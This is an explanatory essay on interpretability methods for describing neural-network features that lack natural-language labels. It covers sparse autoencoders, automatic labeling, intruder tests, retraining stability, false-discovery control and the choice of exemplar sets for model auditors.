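# Describing network features that have no natural-language label

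## What a feature is and why some have no name

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through many intermediate steps, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They usually split the numbers into features, which are patterns of activity they can study one at a time, and label each feature with a word or short phrase such as "Arabic text" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". Some features have no reliable label: they are active on some inputs and zero on others, and may change what the network does next, but no one has proposed a phrase that predicts this behavior well enough to rely on. People who must judge whether a model is safe still have to describe these features and decide whether to leave them in place.

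An auditor who must decide from evidence whether a safety claim about a model holds might start by opening one feature in a viewer. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters judged features using a similar screen, which showed the 20 texts on which the feature fired most strongly, an estimate of which output words the firing makes more likely, and a random sample of texts with weaker firing. The raters looked for a clear pattern in all 20 texts and in the random sample, which is a fairly high bar, but the paper still warns that the method relies heavily on subjective judgment.

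*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that fires on a deceptive promise in a dialogue, a deceptive cadence in music (chords that prepare one ending and move to another), an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture whose most striking object turns out to be background. If the auditor had these five examples, "an expectation that gets revised" would loosely fit them all. It would also fit most jokes and detective stories, and the auditor would not know whether the feature fires on those. The auditor therefore could not say what the examples share, but could not rule out that they share something.

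### Directions and superposition

At each layer of a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own list of numbers, which can be read as a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in that space. If two features with directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ are present with strengths, or activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the token's list is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. Although the features combine by simple addition, whether a feature is present can depend on the input in an arbitrarily complicated way.

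In the same paper, Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of "feature" and are not happy with any of them. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it counts cat-plus-car as a feature alongside cat and car. "A property that humans understand" would wrongly exclude a chemical structure that AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, might rely on but nobody yet understands. They settle provisionally on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single neuron. This definition allows for features without names, though they concede that it is slightly circular.

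In real networks, features often don't correspond to single neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

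Overlap causes interference, which means that one feature's presence looks like a slight presence of its neighbors. Interference does little harm when features rarely occur together. It also does less harm in large spaces, where the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Some features may get no direction. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which revisits the toy network with all features equally important, describes a partial regime in which directions overlap but the network still leaves some features out.

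### The sparse autoencoder

To pull overlapping features apart, researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the encoder computes an activation $f_i$ for each dictionary entry $i$ from the activity $\mathbf{x}$:

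$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the entries' directions, each multiplied by its activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i$$

Training minimizes the average of $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\|\mathbf{W}^{dec}_i\|$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes activation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is a candidate feature.

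In a toy example, suppose the activity has two dimensions and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The encoder uses the same directions with a bias of −0.2 each, and the decoder bias is zero. For the activity (2, 0), the products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Adding the bias and clipping at zero gives activations of 1.8, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (1.8, 0). With $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. A perfect copy, with an activation of 2, would have a loss of 0.80, so training favors the slightly wrong answer. If the first two patterns occur together at strength 2 each, the activity is (1, 1.73) and the products are 1, 1 and −2. The two patterns' activations are then 0.8 each, less than half of what each pattern gets alone. This reduction is called interference, and because of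 it the method needs features that seldom occur together.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the layer's activity, so the dictionaries may miss up to 35 percent of it. In the largest dictionary, about 65 percent of the latents never fired across a sample of ten million tokens. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether a model really consists of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

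### Where labels come from

People can't label millions of latents by hand, so a language model does it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The researchers run ten million tokens of text through the model they are studying and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they then show a second language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description of what the excerpts have in common. They estimate that this costs about 200 dollars per million latents.

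A latent's label depends on which examples the labeler sees. Paulo and colleagues found that excerpts from the strongest firings produce specific labels that miss the weaker firings, while excerpts from the whole range can produce labels too broad to be informative. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows the labeler ten documents on which the latent fires and ten on which it does not, for contrast. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) objects to grading latents through written labels at all, because choices about the prompt are likely to affect the result.

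Most of these prompts push the labeler to produce a phrase whatever it sees. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) criticizes the underlying assumption that every feature has a meaning a phrase can express. A few prompts let the labeler report that a feature has no clear meaning. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), the labeler grades each feature as clear, as broad or noisy, or as an apparent mixture. In *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), it can answer "Uninterpretable" when neither the texts that activate the feature nor the feature's effect on output words makes sense. That answer depends on the labeler and the prompt as well as the feature, and at least three different situations can produce it.

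### Three reasons for a missing label

A feature may have no name because people have no word for the concept. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, while English uses "blue" for both, though English speakers can still see the difference. Pierucci and colleagues would treat a model's feature as a candidate for such a concept when it appears reliably across a defined set of contexts, when changing it changes what the model does, and when proposed labels stay weak or keep shifting even though the feature is stable.

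A supposed feature may also be a mixture, in which case the auditor is looking for a shared meaning that does not exist. Training can favor mixtures because they can lower the loss. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate such mixtures but do not always succeed.

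A latent can also be an artifact of the dictionary, although this is hard to show. Several groups had noticed latents that fire on more than 10 percent of all tokens, or even more than half, but it was unclear whether these reflected real computation. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they do. By contrast, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes possible artifacts, latents that fire very selectively but whose removal changes nothing. The paper hypothesizes that the autoencoder has captured information in a form that the network does not use.

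The third possibility, probably a common one, is that the labeler was not good enough. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SAEExplainer* from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The default label for one latent on Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features, was about coding syntax and web development. A text written to fit that label produced an activation of zero. Their own trained labeler identified the Dart programming language and its core library, and a text written to fit that description produced an activation of 135.5, well above the latent's recorded maximum of 80.6. They chose this example, but their averages show the same pattern. On one layer of the same model, they tested whether texts written from a label make the latent fire. The default labels scored 21 percent, labels by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40 percent, and theirs scored 46 percent.

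Human labelers also miss some kinds of patterns. The crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tended to name topics, such as text about politics, and to overlook grammar, such as plural nouns. Labelers sometimes look at a feature's inputs when its effect on the output is easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that has no simple description in terms of inputs but, when active, makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Liu and Deng point out that a feature may also steer attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from others, without matching any recognizable word in the input or output. A labeler who sees only the texts that activate the feature could not detect this effect.

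### Human concepts and machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) draw the standard picture of how a model might have concepts that people lack. It has two overlapping regions, H for human concepts and M for machine concepts, which are the distinctions a model draws and uses. The part of M outside H, written M−H, contains the distinctions that the model draws and people don't. Even in the overlap, they expect careful inspection to reveal differences, so that a model's concept of "sentiment" is not quite the same as ours. They use the picture to argue for coining new words, and they acknowledge that the difference between H and M is a premise.

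One proposed illustration of an unnamed concept is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert Go players. AlphaGo may have had a general concept behind the move, but this is conjecture. A study in which chess grandmasters learned concepts extracted from AlphaZero provides stronger evidence, although a chess engine trained without human games is a poor guide to a language model trained on human writing.

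Pierucci and colleagues draw the regions differently. They define H as the part of M containing the model's distinctions that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, so the reach of labels depends on how strictly one interprets "adequately". They also offer a counting argument. Finite descriptions are countable, but the possible ways of dividing a continuous space of internal states are not. Even an actual machine with N possible states has $2^N$ ways to divide them. This shows only that there is room for nameless distinctions, since they acknowledge that most such divisions are arbitrary cuts that no model uses. Their point about search bias is more useful. Researchers mostly look inside the model for properties they can already name, so the familiarity of their findings is little evidence about what else is there. This bias is not evidence that nameless features exist, either.

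One opposing view that Hewitt and colleagues list is that the gap will close by itself as models improve, but they expect machines with superhuman skills to widen it. The evidence on whether separately trained models converge on one representation is contested, and Pierucci and colleagues note that two models could agree on a distinction for which people have no concept. Another opposing view is that existing words suffice if one uses enough of them. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description may be possible for any concept but object that it would be too cumbersome to use. Some researchers rule the question out by definition. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify concepts through natural-language descriptions, and their "unknown concepts" are ones that a researcher could not have specified in advance but may understand fully once they are named.

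A feature counts as unlabeled when no available label predicts its behavior well enough for the purpose at hand. This can be true even if M−H is empty, so an auditor does not have to settle whether it is.

### What an auditor asks of a description

Whether or not a feature has a label, a description of it has to cover when the feature fires, what its firing changes, and how far both accounts hold beyond the inputs examined. The first two correspond to tests that Bricken and colleagues set for a useful decomposition. They wanted the account of firing to hold on diverse data, including artificial examples made to break it. Each part needs separate evidence, because a latent can fire on a very clear pattern and have no effect at all.

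Two interventions help show what changes when a feature fires. Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero or to some typical value. In the toy dictionary above, ablating the first latent on the input (2, 0) subtracts 1.8 × (1, 0) from the activity. Pierucci and colleagues caution that zero does not automatically mean the feature is absent, so the replacement value needs a justification. Steering raises or lowers the activation. When Anthropic steered a chatbot with a Golden Gate Bridge feature, the chatbot worked the bridge into its responses.

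To test a description's reach, the auditor needs held-out inputs, which are kept from whoever writes or studies the description and used only for testing. These should include inputs on which the feature fires weakly. Templeton and colleagues found that the bridge feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The choice of text matters just as much. When Paulo and colleagues ran their ten million tokens through Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens, 15 percent of the latents in a dictionary of about 131,000 never fired. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, in passages of the same length, only 1 percent never fired.

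## Checking that the feature is one thing and that no ordinary description fits

A missing label is weak evidence on its own that a feature is a single thing with no ordinary description. The feature may be a mixture or an artifact of the dictionary, or the labeler may have been careless. It makes sense to begin with a check that needs no description, because when someone grades a feature through its label, a bad label and an incoherent feature produce the same low score.

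### The intruder test

In an intruder test, an evaluator sees several inputs on which a feature fires and one on which it does not, and has to pick the odd one out without being told what the feature is about. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* applied the test to latents from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. Each trial had five passages of 32 tokens, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Four passages made the latent fire, all with strengths from the same decile of its activations, and the intruder made some other latent fire. The researchers highlighted the firing tokens in the four genuine passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.

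The two authors were the human evaluators and averaged 65 percent over 56 latents. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly scored lower, but its scores put the latents in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.85). People can therefore often tell which inputs belong together without a description, and a language model can do much of the sorting.

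Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the test on a model that predicts protein structure. The model's inputs are chains of amino acids, and a latent fires on particular positions in the chain, called residues. In each trial, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw four genuine windows of 33 residues and one intruder. Each latent had 24 to 54 trials and passed if the judge was right in at least half of them, and 17 of the 141 latents passed.

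For a latent with 24 trials, the bar is 12 correct answers. A judge who only guesses would expect 4.8, and the chance of reaching the bar is

$$P(X \ge 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{24} \binom{24}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{24-k} \approx 0.00098$$

so luck is a poor explanation for a pass. With fewer trials the same score means less. Some human scores in the SmolLM2 experiment rest on 8 trials, and a guesser gets at least half of 8 right about 5.6 percent of the time.

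A score above chance does not show what the judge noticed, which in the Boltz-1 experiment was mostly the type of amino acid. A rule that used only the highlighted residues was right in 36 percent of all trials, compared with 34 percent for the judge, and 16 of the 17 passing latents also passed under that rule. In 150 trials where the intruder's most common highlighted residue matched that of the genuine windows, the judge was right only 15 percent of the time. The passing scores are therefore good evidence that the latents respond more to certain amino acids, but poor evidence that they respond to anything about the surroundings. An auditor working with text has the same problem if the genuine passages share a word that the intruder lacks, and needs intruders that also contain that word.

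Highlighting can also reveal the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook found that when they placed the intruder's highlights at random, a rule using only the highlights' positions identified it 80 percent of the time. Copying a real pattern of highlights onto the intruder instead reduced the rule's accuracy to chance. The random highlights in the SmolLM2 experiment may have given its evaluators a similar cue.

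It is also easy to mistake coherent features for incoherent ones. When Jedryszek and Crook limited the judge's answers to 16 tokens, it scored 17 percent on 20 latents already known to detect single amino acids. With 512 tokens, it scored 97 percent. Without those known latents, the first result would have looked like proof that the dictionary held nothing coherent. An auditor should therefore run the test on a few well-understood features first.

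### What the score can hide

A feature may be coherent only when it fires strongly. Human evaluators in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* averaged 78 percent accuracy on the highest activation deciles, against 65 percent overall. The best latents stayed above 75 percent even at low activations, so the problem varies between latents, and an average hides it. Suppose an evaluator is always right in the top four deciles and guesses in the other six, with a 20 percent chance of being right. The average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 52 percent, which exceeds the Boltz-1 threshold even though the evaluator can see no pattern in 60 percent of the latent's firings.

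The remedy is to report a score for each decile, but that takes more trials than these studies ran. The Boltz-1 judge had six trials per decile, and random guessing gets at least three of six right about 10 percent of the time.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* also tried a variant in which all five passages make the latent fire, but one comes from a different decile of firing strength. If a latent meant the same thing at every strength, the evaluator could only guess. When four passages came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time. The passages may differ only in degree for some latents, such as mild and strong anger, while the weak firings of other latents may be about something else.

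A latent that mixes unrelated patterns can also pass the intruder test. Suppose a latent fires equally often on two such patterns, each easy to recognize. Four firing examples all show the same pattern with probability 1/8 and split two and two with probability 3/8. In both cases the intruder is the only example that doesn't match any other, so a careful evaluator finds it. With probability 1/2 the examples split three and one, which leaves two unmatched examples, and the evaluator has to guess which is the intruder. The expected score is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4, or 75 percent.

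An auditor who suspects that a latent mixes two features can sort its firing examples into two piles, then test whether people can spot an intruder from pile B among four examples from pile A. A high score shows that people can tell the piles apart, but not that the latent mixes two features, because people could also tell a cat from four dogs if the latent represented pets. The case for two features is much stronger if the two piles are also associated with different effects on the model's output, or if a retrained dictionary has a separate latent for each pile.

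A low score is just as ambiguous, because the intruder test measures whether the evaluator can see a pattern. A machine concept that people do not share could fail it just as noise does. Pierucci and colleagues' hypothetical feature, which fires on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence and a legal exception, would probably fail because the examples look unrelated. This is a serious gap for someone looking for nameless features, so a failed test is not enough reason to discard a feature.

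### Whether the feature comes back

A coherent latent may still be an artifact of one training run. To check, researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same data from a different random starting point, or seed, and look for a latent that points the same way. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents each for Pythia 160M, another small open model, shared 42 percent of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Even after nine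 seeds on the smaller model, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents had no partner in any other run.

Latents without a partner can still be meaningful. One of them fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that label predicted its firing well. The latent assigned to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words.

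Comparing two runs shows only whether each latent reappeared. To estimate the probability that a latent reappears, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For each latent, they counted the share of the other 95 runs that contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52 percent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in 5 percent or fewer. More training reduced the unstable share to around 8 percent, where it leveled off by ten billion tokens. These results look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the matching rule ignores the encoder, and the models and dictionaries also differ. Few auditors can train 96 dictionaries. With three retrainings, a latent that reappears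 half the time will be absent from all of them one time in eight.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Labels for its latents could still score well, but a much smaller share of the latents was stable across training runs. A good label therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the feature, and checking whether the latent recurs provides useful additional evidence. In the trained model, removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. They tested groups of latents, so a single rare latent could be an exception. The unstable latents as a set also cover much the same region of activation space in every run, so a group of latents may be stable even when its members are not.

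Rejecting Boltz-1 latents for instability would have discarded some useful ones. Jedryszek and Crook found that a stability cutoff of 0.5 would have reduced the judging per successful latent by more than three quarters, while keeping 9 of the 17 that passed. But it would have rejected one that fires on the histidine in a particular three-residue motif of kinases, a family of enzymes. That latent fired on 9 of the 23 copies of the motif in the data and on no other histidine in those proteins. The cutoff would also have rejected four latents for zinc-binding sites. It favored latents that track an amino acid everywhere over those that respond to it only in a specific setting, though the second kind is probably closer to what an auditor is looking for.

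Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether latents stay the same when a dictionary is trained on more data. They compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. For one type of autoencoder, 2 percent of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 17 percent after 25 million and 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference much earlier, so a dictionary can reconstruct well even though most of its latents would change with more data. Loose matches are weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature. For example, one pair with middling similarity had a label about medical research in the small dictionary and one about mathematical expressions and code in the reference.

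### Controlling false discoveries

A search through a whole dictionary will find some latents that look good by luck. Besides the bar of one half, Jedryszek and Crook recorded a looser criterion, a score that guessing would match less than 5 percent of the time. Getting 9 answers right out of 24 is enough to meet it, and 61 of the 141 latents did. If the judge had guessed on all 141, up to 7 would have met it, so luck could account for about 11 percent of the 61. At the bar of one half, which 17 latents passed, the same calculation gives 0.14 lucky passes, or less than 1 percent.

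Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a more formal method called knockoffs. It gives each latent a synthetic copy with the same correlations to the other latents but no information of its own about the outcome, in this case whether a movie review is positive. A classifier then receives both, and each latent gets the score

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

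where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the copy. A useless latent is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. The method picks the lowest threshold $t$ at which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents in a dictionary for Pythia 70M, and 129 passed the threshold at $q = 0.1$. At most 11 latents can have scored below their copies by the same margin, since 12 would give 13/129, which is just over 0.1.

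Despite the paper's title, its method tests whether a latent helps predict sentiment. A good latent for the Dart programming language would fail this test, so the paper's conclusion that the 75 percent of latents that fail are noise or spurious correlations does not follow. The method's guarantee also depends on modeling the activations as Gaussian, which is a doubtful fit because they are often exactly zero. An auditor studying a specific outcome, such as whether the model refuses a request, could use the method to decide which latents to look at first.

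### Splitting and absorption

Some latents fire on most members of a category but not the rest, for no visible reason. One cause is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general latent with several narrower ones. An auditor who examines just one of them sees an arbitrary part of the category.

Another cause is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a latent for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty used in training. Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" are perpendicular directions of length 1, both present at strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ. If the decoder direction of the "lion" latent becomes the sum of the two, its length is √2, and a single activation of 1 reconstructs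 the same activity with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favors leaving the general latent off. The label "starts with L" then wrongly predicts activation on "lion", and a grader may conclude that the label is wrong.

To check for absorption, the auditor lists inputs where a label predicts that the latent will fire but it doesn't, then looks at which other latents fire on them. If a few specific latents cover those inputs, the label may fit the group even though it fits no single member. This check requires a candidate label, so if the general concept has no name, the auditor cannot tell which inputs the latent should have fired on. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not consistently reduce absorption, and that dictionaries trained on less data often did better than the reference.

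### Better descriptions

If the feature passes these checks, the next thing to check is the description. The easiest remedy is a stronger labeler, which roughly doubled the success rate of the default labels in He and colleagues' test on Gemma 2 9B. The auditor can also allow a longer description, as long as each added clause makes it more accurate. Jedryszek and Crook tested the parts of their descriptions separately. The amino acid was right for all 17 passing latents, but the context was confirmed in only 11 of the 16 cases they could test. One description read "proline at structural boundaries". The latent fired on 87 percent of all prolines in the data, and those prolines were, if anything, slightly less likely than average to be at a boundary, so "proline" alone was the better label. The comparison has to be among prolines, because any latent that detects prolines will seem to fit the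 longer description when compared against residues in general.

Another approach, used in *Activation Oracles* (2025), is to train a language model to take another model's activations as input, alongside text, and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The training includes questions and answers about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text around the activations. Earlier decoders of this kind were limited to narrower tasks, including interpreting the directions of sparse autoencoder latents.

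An oracle's answer is hard to grade. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Giving the oracle only the feature's direction would remove the text, but the oracle may have seen few inputs like that in training. An auditor can still test any phrase the oracle proposes on held-out inputs, like any other label. If the oracle proposes nothing useful, that shows little about the feature, because an activation can contain information that the oracle fails to turn into the intended answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) makes this distinction in its study of blind spots for particular concepts.

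*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, looks for the part of a model's activity that the model is ready to put into words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change at one layer affects what the model will write, now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the lens is the average

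$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over positions $t' \ge t$ and a thousand prompts. Multiplying by the matrix $W_U$, which turns final-layer activity into a score for each token, gives one direction per token. An auditor could apply $W_U J_\ell$ to an unlabeled feature's direction and read off the highest-scoring words. A few closely related words at the top would make a candidate label.

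Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the term J-space for the activity that a small number of these token directions can express. According to the paper, the J-space accounts for less than 10 percent of the model's activity and can hold only a few dozen concepts at once. Most features lie outside it, and the model is worse at reporting them.

Information outside the J-space can still have an ordinary name. In one experiment, researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The information that kept it writing in Spanish was outside the edited part, even though people have a word for it. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first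 third of the layers. So the lens can suggest a label, but an empty result does not establish that no label exists.

### Deciding what to do with the feature

After these checks the auditor can do one of four things, and should consider them in this order.

1. Label the feature if any description, however long and whatever its source, predicts held-out inputs well enough for the purpose at weak as well as strong activations. If the label fits only together with the latents that fill its gaps, it belongs to the group.
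2. Split it if its examples fall into piles that evaluators can tell apart and the piles differ in their effects or get separate latents on retraining. Each part then goes through the checks again.
3. Discard it if it fails the intruder test in every decile, does not come back on retraining, and changes nothing when ablated. All three are necessary, because a strange but real concept can fail the first and a rare, specific one can fail the second. Discarding means giving up on a description, and it does not certify the latent as harmless.
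4. Otherwise, go on with it as an unlabeled feature, and record which labelers and descriptions failed, how many retrainings it survived, and its intruder score in each decile. If it is coherent only in its top three deciles, whatever description follows covers 30 percent of its firings, and the other 70 percent remain unexplained.

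## Choosing the examples that stand in for a label

When no label fits a feature, the most direct way to describe it is with an exemplar set, which shows inputs on which the feature fires and inputs on which it does not. A list of the 20 strongest firings is a crude exemplar set, and weaker firings or a different collection of text might suggest another meaning. A good set comes from a procedure that someone else could repeat to find the same pattern.

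### One neuron with several apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran several collections of sentences through BERT, an early language model from Google, and listed the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from novels had characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list looked convincing on its own, but the lists suggested different meanings for the neuron, which the paper calls an interpretability illusion.

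Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons, compared with 14 percent of the random sets. Across four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The researchers also tested random directions in activation space, which there is no reason to regard as features, and both annotators found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets of top sentences for those directions. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction is a feature.

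Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each collection covers only a small region of the model's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ between collections. The model also places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme ones tend to share a topic whatever the direction represents. Finally, some annotators see patterns more readily than others; one found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

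These results concern neurons and whole-sentence activity in BERT, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant to find cleaner directions. Still, checking where the examples come from is easy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) counts how many parts of the Pile, a large mixed text collection, appear among a neuron's top examples. Every set of examples it used came from at least two parts. Two is a low threshold, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

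### What the strongest firings leave out

The strongest firings may be unrepresentative even within one corpus. The invented counts below describe a feature that fires on 10,000 tokens and whose strongest examples look like court citations.

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Firings (invented) | Court citations among them (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | 100 | 96 |
| 50–75% | 400 | 240 |
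| 25–50% | 1,500 | 300 |
| 0–25% | 8,000 | 400 |

The top 20 firings could easily all be court citations, although citations make up only 1,036 of the 10,000, or about 10 percent. Even if weak firings count for less, with each firing weighted by the midpoint of its strength band, citations account for only 21 percent of the total.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a better method. For each feature, it takes up to ten of the strongest firings and five from each quartile (a quarter of all firings, ranked by strength). For the invented feature, citations would make up about 26 percent of the top quartile and 5 percent of each of the others, assuming they are spread evenly through the weakest band. A set of 30 examples would then contain about 12 citations, or 40 percent, which is four times their real share because the method deliberately oversamples the strongest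 firings. The set should therefore show which quartile each example came from, so that readers can average the four quartile shares and bring the estimate back to about 10 percent.

### A procedure that someone else can repeat

The first step is to fix the corpus, including its version, number of tokens and passage length. When Paulo and colleagues lengthened their passages from 256 tokens to 1,024, the length used to train the dictionary, the share of latents that never fired fell from 15 to 5 percent. The number of tokens also matters because about 30 percent of the latents fired at most 200 times in the shorter passages. For those latents, each quartile would contain at most 50 firings before duplicates are removed.

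The auditor should also draw the examples more than once. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the scores of automatically written labels depend on choices such as the corpus and the random draw of examples. One score, purity, measures whether strong firings are exclusive to the labeled concept. The draw accounted for 67 percent of its variance on one model and 62 percent on another. On three of the four scores, the ten best features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance, which usually means no overlap with around 250 features to choose from. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so they did not show that the top features had changed.

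Some of that instability may come from the small sample size. Each corpus had 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, so a feature that fires once per 10,000 tokens would fire about 32 times. But small samples are common, and an auditor can check for the problem by giving two people exemplar sets from different samples. If they see different patterns, the sets are too small or the feature is more varied than either set suggests.

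Duplicates waste space and make a pattern look more common than it is. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) treats two snippets as the same if they differ only in capitalization or spacing. This rule would miss copies of a legal notice that appears on a thousand websites with different dates, so the auditor should also look for near-duplicates. Repetition across features is a separate problem, because an input that strongly activates many features is little help in describing any one of them. In the BERT study, a single Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 neurons.

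The examples should mark where the feature fires. *SAEVerbalizer* shows up to 18 tokens on each side of the strongest firing and uses separate markers for the peak and for every stretch that reaches at least 60 percent of it. It also makes spaces and line breaks visible when the feature fires on them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows only the firing token and up to 32 tokens before it, which suits models that process text from left to right, because later tokens cannot have caused the firing. For images, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) compares masks, which hide every part of the image where the feature does not fire, with heatmaps over the whole image. Masks focus attention but may hide the context that made the feature fire.

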